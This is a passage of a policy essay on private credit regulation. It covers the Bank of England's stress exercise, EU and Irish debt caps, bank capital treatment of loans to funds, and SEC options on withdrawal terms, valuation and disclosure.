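Managers have a stake in the results. British pension schemes have agreed to put 10% of their default funds into private markets by 2030, and a bad headline could slow that investment. That is a poor reason to make the scenario milder, because the savers who are about to buy these assets need the results most.

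AIMA, which represents private credit managers, mentioned "conceptual, operational and resource challenges" but did not estimate their cost. *Private credit firms draft in City advisers* (Lyon, 2026) reported that the Bank allowed participants to bring in outside advisers. That eases the burden on staff, but if several firms hire the same adviser, their answers may be more alike than their behaviour would be.

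### Mandatory reporting and limits on debt

Others think voluntary exercises are not enough. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) called in 2024 for closer supervision of private credit and better reporting. The Lords committee wanted the government to make sure the Bank can collect the information it needs from private credit managers as well as banks. Ponchione and colleagues, who advise fund managers, raise the main objection to more reporting, which is that borrowers want their finances kept confidential. This is a real concern for public disclosure, but a much weaker one for reports to a regulator, because large US banks already give the Federal Reserve the same kind of information about their borrowers.

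A limit on debt would go further, and the EU now has one. Its cap for closed-ended funds is about as strict as the US limit for most BDCs, which must have assets of at least 1.5 times their debt and so at most three times their equity. The 104 heavily indebted US private funds have assets of more than five times their net assets. If one of them lent only to software firms and recovered 36 cents on the dollar from defaulted loans, a 30% default rate would wipe out its investors. If its assets were three times its net assets, the rate would have to reach 52%.

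A cap on borrowing can make a crisis worse by forcing funds to sell when their loans lose value, as the BDC limit did in Chernenko and Scharfstein's simulation. The EU rule partly addresses this by giving managers time to correct a breach they could not control. A cap that stops new borrowing but doesn't force sales would keep most of the benefit.

Ireland's central bank set a precedent for such limits in 2022, when it used the older EU rules to cap the debt of Irish property funds at 60% of their assets. It gave existing funds five years to adjust. A national authority in the EU could also cap the debt of lenders to software companies without new law, but it would have to show that these lenders threatened financial stability.

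### Moving the loans back to banks

Some US officials would prefer banks to make more of these loans. Davies quotes Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve governor in charge of regulation, who told senators that nonbanks compete with banks "without facing the same prudential standards". Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has argued that the growth of private credit shows regulation constrains banks too tightly. Jonathan Gould, who heads another bank regulator, added that banks now carry the same risks through their loans to nonbanks, while supervisors see less of them. Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan, calls the shift to nonbanks regulatory arbitrage.

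For example, suppose a bank must hold capital worth 10% of its risk-weighted assets. If it lends $100 to a software firm, the loan counts in full and the bank needs $10 of capital. If it instead lends $50 to a fund that makes the same $100 loan, and its claim on the fund is safe enough to count at 20% of its value, the bank needs $1 of capital.

But the comparison also supports Davies's objection that returning highly indebted buyouts to banks would expose depositors to losses that investors now bear. In the second case, the fund's investors have put in $50 and take the first losses, so $51 is available to absorb losses from the borrower's failure before they reach the bank's depositors, compared with $10 in the first.

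Software loans alone would pose only a modest danger to banks. If the largest US banks had made all of the roughly $270 billion of software loans and lost 24%, the rate in the ECB's simulation, they would have lost $65 billion, less than a tenth of what they absorbed in this year's Federal Reserve test. The danger would be greater for buyout loans of every kind in a deep recession. Gould's complaint about visibility is the strongest argument for moving the loans to banks, but regulators can get the information without doing so. Banks that lend against a fund's portfolio usually receive regular reports on its loans, and bank supervisors already have the power to ask for those reports.

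### What a regulator could do with a bad result

The Bank of England expects to use the SWES findings to inform policy, supervision and data collection, according to AIMA. There is a recent example in insurance. Some British life insurers pay reinsurers, often abroad, to take over a block of pensions, including both the assets and the obligation to pay the pensions. The Bank's 2025 test of life insurers included a scenario in which their most important arrangement of this kind ended and the assets came back. Insurers could absorb this, but Bailey wrote that it could significantly affect their solvency. In April 2026 the PRA used its existing powers to propose higher capital standards for these deals.

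**Bank capital.** The same powers cover bank lending to funds. The PRA can ask an individual bank for more capital, and the Bank's Financial Policy Committee can direct the PRA to raise requirements on lending to other financial firms. US regulators can change their capital rules without Congress. EU supervisors can add requirements for a single bank, but changing the general risk weights requires EU legislation.

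The cost would be small. If US banks applied a risk weight of 50% instead of 20% to the $74 billion they have paid out to private credit funds, they would need about $2.2 billion more capital, a tiny fraction of what they have. If banks wanted a 10% return on that extra capital, funds would pay up to 0.3 percentage points more for a credit line. Some funds would borrow from insurers or bond investors instead, so the risk could move to institutions that supervisors see less well. The political climate also favors looser capital rules. The Federal Reserve is redrawing its rules, and in November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee kept its benchmark for major banks at 13% while planning lower capital floors, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026).

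**Withdrawal terms.** The SEC could probably tighten withdrawal terms for BDCs by changing its rules, for example to require longer notice. In the EU, a fund that makes loans must be closed-ended unless its manager can show that its withdrawal terms suit its assets. Timing matters more than legal power. Investors who hear that a regulator is about to slow withdrawals will ask for their money first, so a regulator should change the terms when queues are short. The SEC is instead working on widening ordinary investors' access to private markets. Its September proposal (SEC, 2026) would probably bring more money into funds of this type.

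US rules already govern how BDCs value their loans, and the SEC could add to them. For example, it could ask for an explanation when two BDCs' valuations of the same loan differ by more than ten cents on the dollar. Regulating valuations at private funds would be harder. In 2023 the SEC adopted rules that would have required advisers to have their private funds audited every year and to send investors quarterly statements. A federal appeals court struck down the rules in 2024, finding that the SEC had exceeded its authority. Stricter valuation rules for private funds would probably need an act of Congress. So would a tighter debt limit for BDCs, because Congress set the current one.

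Disclosure is the easiest change to make. The SEC can amend both its confidential form and the public filings of BDCs, and it is already doing so for other purposes. The SEC's *Investment Adviser Performance-Based Compensation Modernization* (2026) would make BDCs report performance fees separately. The SEC could use the same procedure to require each BDC to report how many of its software borrowers kept less than 90% of last year's revenue from existing customers, and how much it has lent them. Reporting totals instead of names would protect the borrowers, and investors could compare funds by a measure closer to their real exposure than an industry label.
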